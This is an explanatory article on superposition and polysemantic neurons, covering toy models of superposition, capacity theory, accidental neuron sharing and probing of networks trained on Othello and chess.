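# Superposition and Polysemantic Neurons in Small Game-Playing and Specialist Networks

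## What do "feature", "polysemantic neuron" and "superposition" mean?

An artificial neural network is a long calculation whose constants are learned from examples. Its basic units are neurons, and many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has independent numbers to hold them, so the properties share numbers. Both terms come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal numbers produce its outputs. They describe an obstacle in that field, because a person could read a network neuron by neuron if each neuron stood for one thing, but this usually fails.

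Much of the work on superposition concerns language models, which train on text about nearly everything. A network trained only on games of Othello or chess seems to need to represent far fewer properties, so those properties should have less need to share dimensions. Testing this idea requires distinguishing three claims: that a neuron has several meanings, that the directions of two features overlap, and that there are more features than dimensions. Evidence for the first claim is often mistaken for evidence for the third.

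### Neurons, activation vectors and features

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and an older one of the same color, and the trapped discs change color. OthelloGPT, a much-studied network, receives the moves of a game so far and must predict a legal next move. The list of moves doesn't directly show the current position, so it helps the network to work out something like the board, for instance whether square e4 holds an opponent's disc.

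A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinearity. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs. Their outputs, written in order, form the layer's activation vector. If the vector has m numbers, it is a point in a space of m dimensions.

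OthelloGPT is a transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for each position in its input sequence, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately and contain the neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reason to look at these neurons just after the nonlinearity is that it acts on each one separately, so a single neuron has some chance of meaning something by itself. No operation singles out individual coordinates of the residual stream, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights around it to match would leave the network's outputs unchanged.

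A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "e4 holds an opponent's disc". There is no agreed definition beyond that. Gurnee and colleagues want a property that most humans would recognize. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature to affect what the network does, but they allow that networks may use concepts for which people have no words. That possibility matters for board games because a list of properties drawn from the rules contains only things that people can name.

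How does a layer hold a feature? The usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the activation space, and that the activation vector h is roughly a weighted sum of directions:

h ≈ f1·w1 + f2·w2 + … + fn·wn

Here w1 is the direction of the first feature and f1 is its value, say 1 when e4 holds an opponent's disc and 0 when it does not. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings. One known exception comes from *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), which scaled up the activations of one layer of an image classifier without changing their direction. The classifier then labeled a picture of a cougar as a cheetah. The label should not have changed if direction alone carried the meaning.

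### What a polysemantic neuron looks like

Researchers usually find polysemantic neurons by examining the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. Black and colleagues show a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe to boats. Another, in the language model GPT-2 Medium, responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

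Nobody has a reliable count of polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post about the terminology, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2 in words. Its short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2 percent. The rest are not necessarily polysemantic, because a neuron would also fail this test if it had no pattern at all or a single pattern that is hard to put into words.

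Deciding whether the inputs a neuron responds to are "unrelated" also takes judgment. A neuron that responds to an opponent's disc on e4 and to one on e5 may look polysemantic to a newcomer, while an Othello player sees the discs as part of a line worth capturing. The post gives a simpler example, a four-neuron network that learned to multiply two numbers x and y. A network can compute the product from the squares of x + y and x − y, and the sum and the difference are the natural features for that calculation. Someone who takes x and y as the features instead may think one of the neurons has two meanings, because it can fire when either number is large.

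### Two meanings without overlap

A layer with two neurons might represent two features, f1, which is 1 when e4 holds an opponent's disc, and f2, which is 1 when c3 does. In the simplest arrangement, the first neuron outputs f1 and the second outputs f2, so the features' directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). An opponent's disc on e4 then raises both neurons' outputs, and one on c3 lowers the first and raises the second, so each neuron responds to both squares.

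Yet the two directions still stand at right angles. Their inner product (multiply the vectors number by number, then add) is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so a reading along one direction picks up nothing of the other. Add the two neurons' outputs, multiply by 0.71, and out comes f1 exactly. Subtract the first from the second, multiply by 0.71, and out comes f2. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this rotation to make the point that polysemantic responses depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas the inner products between directions do not. (Neurons behind a ReLU cannot go below zero, so there the trick needs a first neuron with a resting level above zero, which the disc on c3 can lower.)

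If n features each have a direction in a layer of m neurons, and n is larger than m, at least two of the directions must overlap, because a space of m dimensions holds only m mutually perpendicular directions. When two directions overlap, meaning their inner product is nonzero, at least one neuron must take part in both. However, two directions can share a neuron without overlapping, and they can overlap even in a layer with hundreds of dimensions to spare.

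The post on terminology lists further ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. Training may settle on a solution that works well enough but mixes features untidily. Two features that nearly always occur together can share a neuron with little loss. A network might also store information in some form other than directions. The post gives no concrete demonstration of these alternatives in a real model, and says superposition probably still causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity people observe. The evidence for polysemanticity without superposition is stronger in small networks. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which features came to share neurons even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

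### The definition of superposition

Barez and colleagues, like Gurnee and colleagues, define superposition as having more features than dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, instead put two conditions on a set of features, and Shi and colleagues adopt them:

1. Interference: the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other.
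2. Recoverability: a single decoder, meaning one function from the activation vector to the feature values, reads back every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

The usual measure of recovery is R², which equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. A perfect reading scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The rotated layer fails the first condition, even if its neurons appear to mix features. The second condition rules out directions so crowded that the values can't be recovered. Neither condition requires more features than dimensions, so testing for that strong form of superposition requires a separate count. Shi and colleagues count the features that one decoder can read back and divide by the layer's width, m. A result above 1 means that the layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

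A reading along w1 returns f1 plus a share of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with w1. Researchers call this error interference. Two facts limit it. First, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, so a space with many dimensions contains far more of them than exactly perpendicular ones. Second, if features are sparse, meaning that each is present on a small share p of inputs, few of them are active together and little interference occurs.

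### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through a case small enough to check by hand. A layer has one dimension and must store two features, each present with probability p, independently of the other. Suppose the first feature is that a move to a1 would flip six discs in a row, and the second is that a move to h8 would do the same. Both are rare, whereas an opponent's disc on e4 is far too common for sharing the dimension to be worthwhile. The layer stores the difference between the two features, h = f1 − f2, so their directions are 1 and −1, which overlap as much as two directions can.

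One decoder estimates f1 as ReLU(h) and f2 as ReLU(−h). For p = 0.05, the table compares it with the best linear decoder, which estimates f1 as 0.05 + h/2.

| f1, f2 | h | Share of inputs | ReLU reading of f1, f2 | Best linear reading of f1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 90.25% | 0, 0 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 4.75% | 1, 0 | 0.55 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 4.75% | 0, 1 | −0.45 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.25% | 0, 0 | 0.05 |

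The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are present and cancel. This happens with probability p², so the mean squared error on each feature is p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features get rarer. The linear decoder's R² is at most 1/2 for every p, because half of the variance of h comes from the other feature and a linear function of h cannot remove it.

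Summed over both features, the ReLU decoder's error is 2p², or 0.005. A layer that kept f1 perfectly and always treated f2 as absent would have an error of p, or 0.05, which is ten times as much. Sharing gives the lower error as long as p is below 1/2. A fairer comparison is with a layer that always outputs the average value of f2. Its error is p(1 − p), or 0.0475, and sharing beats it only when p is below 1/3. The linear decoder's total error is also 0.0475, so with a purely linear readout, storing the second feature is no better than dropping it and guessing its average. The benefit of sharing in this example therefore comes entirely from the nonlinearity. Prieto and colleagues use the term "non-linear superposition" for cases where no linear decoder meets the tolerance.

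Superposition can also be linear. Prieto and colleagues show that a linear decoder is enough when the features vary together so closely that all their variation fits into m dimensions. For example, an Othello square is empty, holds a disc of the player to move, or holds an opponent's disc. These are three features, of which exactly one is present. If their directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, the inner product of the activation vector with each direction is 1 for the feature that is present and −1/2 for the other two. Multiplying by two thirds and adding one third gives exactly 1 or 0. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions with overlapping directions, no error and no ReLU. This is only modest compression, though, because any two of the values determine the third. Judging how much a network compresses its features requires knowing how far they determine each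 other, as well as how many there are.

### What the tools can show

These examples assume the directions are known. In a trained network, researchers have to estimate them and then test whether the network uses them. Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels. At the lowest, some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activations. At the second, a stated class of decoder can read the feature. At the third, the direction itself is identified. At the fourth, a reconstruction can replace the activations without disturbing the output. At the fifth, an intervention on the feature changes behavior by the claimed route. At the sixth, the account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another, and most confusion comes from treating evidence that a feature can be read out as evidence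 that the network uses it.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains to read one named property from a network's activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained probes on an Othello network to predict, for example, whether there was a black disc on e4. If a probe succeeds on new games, the information is present in readable form, but later layers may not use it. Even networks with random weights make many functions of their input linearly readable. In a chess study that Shi and colleagues cite, probes on an untrained network scored 0.89 on castling rights, which correlate with the move number. A probe's failure doesn't show that the feature is absent, either. If h = f1 − f2, a linear reading of f1 from h has a poor R² although both features are present, yet with a threshold at h =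 1/2 the same reading is right about f1 on 99.75 percent of inputs. A more flexible probe can find what a linear one misses, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021) repeats a warning that it may also infer features the network never uses.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that doesn't need a list of properties from the researcher. It learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions, with only a few entries active at a time. The entries are called latents, and the researcher guesses what each one means from the inputs that activate it. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary, so its size doesn't show how many features the network has. Tidy latents don't prove superposition either, since Barez and colleagues note that an SAE can return them where there is none. Even accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the right directions.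 Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two SAE designs explained about two thirds of the variance, but only 3 of the directions had a close match in the dictionary. Another design recovered nearly all the directions in the same setting. A latent is therefore a candidate feature, and how reliable it is depends on the method and the data.

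A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using sparse latents, whereas an SAE describes activations. This lets a researcher trace how strongly one latent feeds another in a later layer. The direct contribution is the first latent's activity on the given input times a number that depends only on the transcoders' weights. However, those weights describe the original layers only as far as the transcoders match them, and Shi and colleagues point out that a bound on the mismatch does not bound the error in the traced contributions. The method also does not capture how attention routed the information.

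Ablation directly tests whether a network uses a component. The researcher sets a neuron, a latent or a direction to zero, or to its average, and measures how the output changes. If the network then fails on moves that depend on e4 but on few others, the component mattered for those moves. Barez and colleagues advise comparing the result with the effect of removing the same number of random components. Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the loss (the prediction error that training minimizes) by 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters, and by 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion. An effect as small as the second doesn't show that the network ignores French, since other components may carry the same information. Even a large effect doesn't reveal what the component represents, and removing a polysemantic neuron damages every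 feature that shares it.

### Why researchers turn to small networks

In a toy model, the feature directions are parameters that researchers can read directly. For a large language model, there is no list of features against which to check a probe or a dictionary. Networks trained on board games fall in between. Their feature directions are unknown, but the rules of the game supply a list of properties, and a short program can compute for every position where the discs are, which moves are legal and which discs each move would flip. A researcher who suspects that a neuron responds only to e4 can test that on a large number of positions.

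The list is partial, as Shi and colleagues stress. A network may represent regularities that no rulebook mentions, and it may not represent some that an expert would use. In the chess study, linear probes had F1 scores below 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategic concepts (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is the best score), and the SAEs did worst on those same concepts. An SAE may lack a latent for such a concept because the network barely represents it, rather than because the SAE failed.

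## When does a toy network store several features in the same neurons?

In a toy model, researchers invent the features, so they can change the data and watch superposition appear or disappear. Most of this work goes back to the model in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Others had already suggested that networks store more features than they have dimensions, but the team knew of no unambiguous demonstration and set out to provide one. They explained that features share neurons because the network has too few dimensions. A later explanation is that features can also end up on the same neuron by chance, even when the network has enough dimensions.

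### The model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In the basic version all features have the same p and vary independently. The network multiplies x by a matrix of weights W, which squeezes the n numbers into m:

h = Wx

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, written wᵢ. The network then tries to recover x from h:

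x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and multiplying h by it takes the inner product of h with every feature's direction. The network then adds a bias b to each result and applies the ReLU. Because the same W writes the features and reads them, there is no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average of

I1(x1 − x′1)² + I2(x2 − x′2)² + … + In(xn − x′n)²

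where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In a real network some features affect the score much more than others. A floppy-ear detector, for example, is very useful to an image classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart.

The m numbers in h are not strictly neurons, because no nonlinearity acts on them and rotating them leaves the output unchanged, as with the residual stream. The experiment can therefore show whether directions overlap and whether there are more features than dimensions, but not what a single neuron would respond to.

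For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained the network without the final ReLU. That version always keeps the m most important features, gives each a dimension of its own and drops the rest, however rare the features are. Its loss behaves roughly like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. Storing another feature at full length lowers the first sum, but every overlap raises the second, whether the inner product is positive or negative. For a linear network the trade is never worth making once the dimensions have run out.

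The ReLU changes the second sum. If feature i is present with value 1 and every other feature is absent, the output for feature j is ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ), which should be zero. It is zero whenever the inner product is negative, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive overlaps. Overlap therefore adds little error on inputs with one feature present, and when p is small, most nonzero inputs contain only one feature.

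### Own dimension, shared direction or nothing

With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the outcome depends on p, the probability that each feature is present. When every feature is always present, the network represents the two most important features in a dimension each and leaves out the other three. At p = 0.2 it stores four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions, and leaves out the fifth. At p = 0.1 it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon. A larger run with 20 features and 5 dimensions, in which each feature had 0.7 times the importance of the one before, showed the same pattern. As p fell, the less important features began to overlap first and the most important ones later.

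A feature may get its own dimension, share a direction with others, or not be stored at all. To see how sparsity and importance determine which happens, Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to two features and one dimension. They fixed one feature's importance at 1, varied the other's from 0.1 to 10 and varied p from 1 down to 0.01, training ten networks for each combination. They plotted the results as a phase diagram, like those that show when water is ice, liquid or steam. They also drew a theoretical version by comparing three candidate solutions: keep only one feature (W = [1, 0]), keep only the other (W = [0, 1]), or store both in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]).

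The losses of these candidates take only a few lines to work out. A dropped feature costs its importance times its variance, p/3 − p²/4, since the bias can at least supply its average. Storing both features costs nothing unless both are present. If their values are 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5 and the network outputs 0.5 and 0, so each reading is off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two such random numbers has an average square of 1/6, so sharing costs p²(1 + I)/6, where I is the importance of the second feature. If I is at most 1, sharing has the lowest loss when

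p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

For two equally important features, that means p must be below 4/7, or about 0.57. The limit was 1/3 for the yes-or-no features in the earlier example, because two of those always cancel completely. A less important second feature must be rarer to justify interfering with the first. The limit is 0.44 if the second feature is half as important as the first, and 0.16 if it is a tenth as important.

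The loss curves of two candidates for W cross at the boundary, so the best W jumps from [1, 0] to [1, −1] with no intermediate values. The trained networks showed the same kind of jump.

The theoretical map compares only the candidates the team thought of. Shi and colleagues cite a comment on the original paper in which Tom McGrath calculated that there is another region when the network has no bias. If both features are common and important, both weights can settle near 0.71 with the same sign. The layer then stores a blend of the two features, and no decoder can determine which of them was present. The trained map records where training ended up, which may not be the best solution.

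### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With hundreds of features, the directions still fall into small regular groups. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured the number of dimensions per stored feature as p fell. This ratio stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of p because the network had arranged its features in opposite pairs. Elsewhere they found triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms (eight points in three dimensions). The groups lay at right angles to one another, so each feature interfered only with the others in its group.

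The triangle shows what such a group can and cannot store. Its three directions are the ones used earlier for the three states of an Othello square, but in the toy model any number of the features can be present at once. Each pair of directions has an inner product of −1/2. The table gives the readings with b = 0 when all the features present have the same value t, and how often each case occurs if p = 0.05.

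| Features present | h | Readings | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 85.7% |
| Only the first (likewise for the others) | t·w1 | t, 0, 0 | 13.5% for the three cases together |
| First and second (likewise for other pairs) | −t·w3 | t/2, t/2, 0 | 0.7% for the three cases together |
| All three | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.01% |

When one feature is present with value t, its two neighbors get readings of −t/2, which the ReLU removes. Recovery is then exact for three features in two dimensions, at any value of t. When two features are present with value t, each gets a reading of t/2. A better decoder could correct this by multiplying the three inner products by two thirds and subtracting the smallest result from each, which gives t, t, 0. But when all three are equally present, their directions add up to zero. As Shi and colleagues stress, this input produces the same h as an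 empty one, so no decoder can tell them apart.

A pentagon packs features more tightly. Each direction has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbors and −0.81 with the other two. The ReLU removes only the negative interference, and the network compensates for the rest by learning a slightly negative bias and slightly longer directions. The pentagon is regular when p = 0.05 for all five features. If one feature becomes rarer, the other four spread into its space. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than they are, the arrangement collapses into two opposite pairs and the network no longer represents the rare feature.

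Elhage and colleagues warned that some of their results looked "too elegant to be true" and that at least part was probably specific to their model. Later work supports the warning, showing that the shapes change with the loss and the data. The general tradeoff between storing a feature and interfering with others has held up better.

The shapes change when features are correlated, which matters for board games because the state of one square is informative about its neighbors. When two features always appeared together, the toy network put them at right angles if there was room. With less room, it placed them side by side, and with less still, it merged them into a single direction for their sum. It put features that never appeared together in opposite directions. In a run with two sets of ten correlated features and ten dimensions, the features within each set were almost perpendicular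 to one another, and the overlaps were between the sets. Prieto and colleagues later found that correlated features can also help to reconstruct one another, in which case their directions form clusters and rings. Predicting how much features will interfere therefore requires knowing which of them occur together, as well as how often each one occurs.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

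A feature in an opposite pair seems to use half a dimension, and one in a triangle two thirds. Elhage and colleagues had a formula for this fraction, and Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, built a theory around it under the name of capacity:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator includes j = i. If wᵢ is perpendicular to all other directions, only that term remains and Cᵢ is 1. In a triangle of unit-length directions, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4, so each feature has a capacity of 2/3. In a pentagon, the sum is 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 2/5. A feature with no direction has a capacity of 0 by definition. The capacities of all features add up to at most m. Three features at 2/3 use up exactly two dimensions, and so do five at 2/5.

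A network has limited capacity to divide among its features. Training should divide it so that an extra unit would lower the loss by the same amount whichever feature received it. If capacity has diminishing returns, the loss is lowest when features share dimensions, but if it has increasing returns, each feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing.

To find out when each happens, Scherlis and colleagues used a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has to output v1x1² + v2x2² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, but it has fewer neurons than features. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it, and the network adds the results. Here the neurons do have a nonlinearity, and the network computes with its features besides storing them. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

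(k − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

with the second sum again over pairs of different features. The first sum measures how badly the network gets each feature's own contribution wrong. The second comes from products such as x1x2, which appear in the output when directions overlap, although the target doesn't contain them. The number k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its variance. It is large when most of the variation comes from rare, large values. The larger k is, the less the overlaps matter relative to the rest.

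The best allocation changes at k = 3, the kurtosis of the normal distribution. When k is at or below 3, the network does best by representing the m most important features fully and ignoring the others. When k is above 3, each feature with importance between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ gets a fraction of a dimension. More important features still get a full dimension each, and less important ones are not represented. Here λ is the marginal value of capacity, set so that the capacity given to all features adds up to m.

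Sparsity raises the kurtosis. A feature that is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise uniformly distributed over a range centered on zero, has kurtosis k = 9/(5p), which is above 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.5, the kurtosis is 3.6 and features can share neurons only within a narrow range of importance, where the most important is at most 1.3 times as important as the least. At p = 0.05, the kurtosis is 36 and the most important can be up to 17.5 times as important as the least.

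The threshold is only a rough guide for other networks, because it comes from a network with squaring neurons, a particular loss and independent features. Shi and colleagues caution that it doesn't apply to sparse features in general, and features on a game board are not independent. A yes-or-no feature that is present on a fraction p of inputs, shifted so that its mean is zero, has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3. That exceeds 3 only if the feature is present on fewer than about 21 percent of inputs or on more than about 79 percent. A square that held an opponent's disc a third of the time would score 1.5, which suggests that common properties like this one are poor candidates for sharing neurons.

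Scherlis and colleagues also trained both kinds of toy network with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU (a smoothed ReLU) nonlinearities. The results were broadly the same each time. Common features jumped sharply between having a full dimension and having none, while rare features had a region where they shared dimensions. But in the Elhage model with six features and three dimensions, a feature could stay in superposition even if it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest, which never happened in the quadratic model.

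The geometry also differed. The Elhage model forms many small groups of features, so a suitable rotation leaves each coordinate with only a few features, often two. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large group, and each neuron mixes many of them no matter how the space is rotated. Two networks with the same number of features per dimension can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to interpret.

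### When identical features get unequal treatment

In the examples so far, features disappeared because they were less important or less frequent than others. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) shows that features can also disappear when they are all alike. The experiments trained the Elhage model with 10,000 equally important features, an average of 50 present per input, and varied the layer's width m. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished them. One group had directions of ordinary length, and the other had directions of length close to zero. As the layer widened, more features joined the represented group, until at a critical width every feature had a direction. Guo, Liu and Gore call the regime below this width partial representation and the regime above it full representation.

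Partial representation is still superposition. The networks stored more than m features at every width, and Guo and colleagues derive why. Their derivation starts with m features in perpendicular directions and adds one more, opposite to one of them. If the features are independent, the gain from adding it is proportional to p. The added error is proportional to p² because it occurs only when both features in the opposing pair are present. When p is small, the gain is therefore always larger than the added error.

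A network stops short of storing every feature when storing another would add more error through interference than leaving it out. Leaving a feature out adds a fixed error, roughly the average of its squared value over all inputs. Storing it exposes it to interference from all the other stored features, and adds interference to them. In a layer with m dimensions that stores many more than m features, the lowest achievable average squared overlap between directions is close to 1/m. With 50 features present and values drawn between 0 and 2, as in these experiments, the interference on a reading has a variance of about 50 × (4/3)/m. At m = 265 its standard deviation is about 0.5, half the average value of a feature that is present. In a much narrower layer the interference would be larger than the signal, and leaving some features out would then give a lower error.

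Weighing the two costs against each other gives the critical width

m* ≈ E log(n/E)

up to a constant factor, where E is the average number of features present at once. For n = 10,000 and E = 50 the formula gives 265. The total number of features enters only through the logarithm. With E still at 50, ten times as many features would raise the result by less than half, but doubling E at n = 10,000 would raise it by about three quarters. This bears directly on narrow data, since restricting a network to one game might shorten the list of features without reducing the number present on a typical input.

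Well below m*, the error comes mostly from dropped features, so it grows in proportion to E and hardly improves with width. Well above m*, it comes from interference, grows roughly with the square of E and falls as 1/m. If some features are more frequent than others, the frequent ones get directions first and take up more than an equal share of the dimensions. The critical width is then larger, because the rarest features get directions only at larger widths, but the loss is lower.

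These results confirm the 2022 model's basic tradeoff and extend it to layers with thousands of features. Earlier work on very large toy models assumed that every feature gets a direction, but Guo and colleagues show that this holds only above the critical width. Their theory treats interference as normally distributed noise and covers only simple forms of correlation, in which all features are interchangeable. They point to some agreement with language models, since Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Gore found in 2025 that the loss of open-source models also falls in inverse proportion to width. This is indirect support at best, because it concerns the size of the error and doesn't reveal any feature's direction. The team says that whether the results extend to other architectures remains to be checked.

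### Sharing by accident

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) describe how features can share neurons even when a layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism. It uses nearly the same network as before, without biases and with m at least as large as n. The two important changes are that every training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1, and that the loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute values of the activations in h.

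The penalty makes the individual coordinates of h matter, much as a nonlinearity would. For a direction of length 1, the penalty is 10λ if the direction is spread evenly over 100 coordinates, with a weight of 0.1 on each, but only λ if it uses a single coordinate. Training therefore pushes every feature toward a single coordinate, so it makes sense to call the coordinates neurons.

Each feature starts with small random weights on all m neurons and is most likely to end up on the neuron where its starting weight is largest. The benefit of representing the feature makes each weight grow in proportion to its current size, while the penalty shrinks it at a constant rate. For feature i, weights larger than λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) therefore grow and smaller ones shrink to zero. This threshold rises as |wᵢ| approaches 1, so more weights fall below it and shrink, until only one nonzero weight is left. Because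 there are at least as many neurons as features, interference between features is weak during this process, and each feature's weights change almost independently of those of other features.

Two features can therefore have the same winning neuron, say one for dogs and one for airplanes. If their weights have the same sign, each feature activates the other's output. That error quickly shrinks one or both weights, and the features separate. If the signs are opposite, the unwanted output is negative and the ReLU removes it. The network then makes no error on any training input, so training doesn't separate the features. The neuron ends up with a positive weight for dogs and a negative weight for airplanes.

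The expected number of collisions follows from a short calculation. Whichever neuron wins for one feature, the chance that the same neuron wins for another is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1)/(2m)

If 100 features are each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is 4,950/1,000, or about 5. Even with ten neurons for every feature, the chance that no two features share one is below 1 percent. This is the birthday problem, in which a fairly small group of people is likely to include two with the same birthday.

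The formula agrees with the one in *Incidental polysemanticity*, but it counts initial collisions. About half of these have opposite signs and survive, which leaves roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons, or 2.5 in the example. The paper tested this estimate by training networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The estimate is 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. The counts followed the predicted trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

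Such a neuron has two meanings, and the directions of its two features overlap completely because they are opposite, with an inner product of −1. A ReLU recovers both features without error on the training data, so the pair meets the two conditions that Prieto and colleagues set for superposition, even though features don't outnumber dimensions.

In a comment published with the report, a reader objected that the result depends on features never appearing together. If they sometimes did, their values would cancel, and training would push the network to separate them. The reader expected polysemanticity to fall, probably to zero if features appeared together often enough and training ran long enough. One of the researchers agreed that the assumption mattered and that an experiment varying how often features appear together would be useful, but he thought the assumption was fairly realistic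 because most unrelated features rarely occur together. For many properties of a game board, the assumption seems weak because a position has many discs on it at once, although two particular rare threats may almost never occur together.

The penalty is another unusual choice, and the report concedes that it isn't the main reason coordinates matter in modern networks. Shi and colleagues note that noise during training can play the same role and that Lecomte's team also observed the effect in trained models. Nobody has established how much of the polysemanticity in ordinary networks comes from chance.

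### What happens when the layer gets wider

The two causes have different effects when researchers add neurons. If the network is short of dimensions, it uses new ones to store features it previously dropped. Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of stored features, as long as many features were still not stored. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the number of stored features per dimension rose with width and peaked near the critical width. A moderately wider layer can therefore be as crowded as before, or more crowded. Crowding eases once the network has no more features to add, and the shortage ends when the number of dimensions, m, reaches the number of features, n.

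Accidental sharing has no such end point at m = n. Doubling the width halves the number of collisions, and they become unlikely only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. For 100 features:

| Neurons | Features that cannot have their own dimension | Expected colliding pairs | Expected shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | formula does not apply | formula does not apply |
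| 100 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 200 | 0 | 25 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Widening a layer is therefore a workable but resource-intensive fix when features share neurons because there are too few, and it works poorly when the sharing is accidental. For accidental sharing, *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes changing the course of training instead. One idea, which the team had not tried, is to copy a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and train further in the hope that each copy comes to represent one of the features.

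Another possible test is to retrain the network from a different random start. Chance collisions should pair different features each time, while sharing caused by a shortage of neurons may produce the same pairings again. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, for example, consistently assigned opposite directions to features that never occur together. The test is weaker when all the features have similar statistics, because a shortage then favors no particular pairing and the groups will also vary between runs.

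The width test is harder to apply to a real network than it appears from the table, because n is unknown. If a neuron stays polysemantic in a wider layer, it may be polysemantic by accident, or the layer may still be too narrow for features that nobody has listed.

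## Can a small network compute with shared neurons, or only store features in them?

Most of the toy networks described so far only had to reproduce their inputs, but a network that plays a board game has to derive new facts from the board position. In Othello, a move to e3 flips a disc on e4 if e3 is empty, e4 holds an opponent's disc and e5 holds one of the player's own. None of these facts is enough alone, so some layer has to combine them into a feature that its input did not contain. Researchers call this computation in superposition when a layer computes more such new features than it has neurons. People have designed networks that do this, and a few small networks have learned to, but the outcome depends heavily on how many features are present at once and on the loss used in training.

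### Why an AND needs a neuron

Let f1 be 1 when e4 holds an opponent's disc, and f2 be 1 when e5 holds one of the player's own. Once a layer stores both features, a later layer can read either one with a weighted sum. But no weighted sum can compute their logical AND, which is 1 only when both are present. The sum must not change when f1 appears alone, so f1 needs a weight of 0, and the same holds for f2. With both weights at 0, the sum doesn't change when both features appear either.

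One neuron solves the problem:

f1 AND f2 = ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1)

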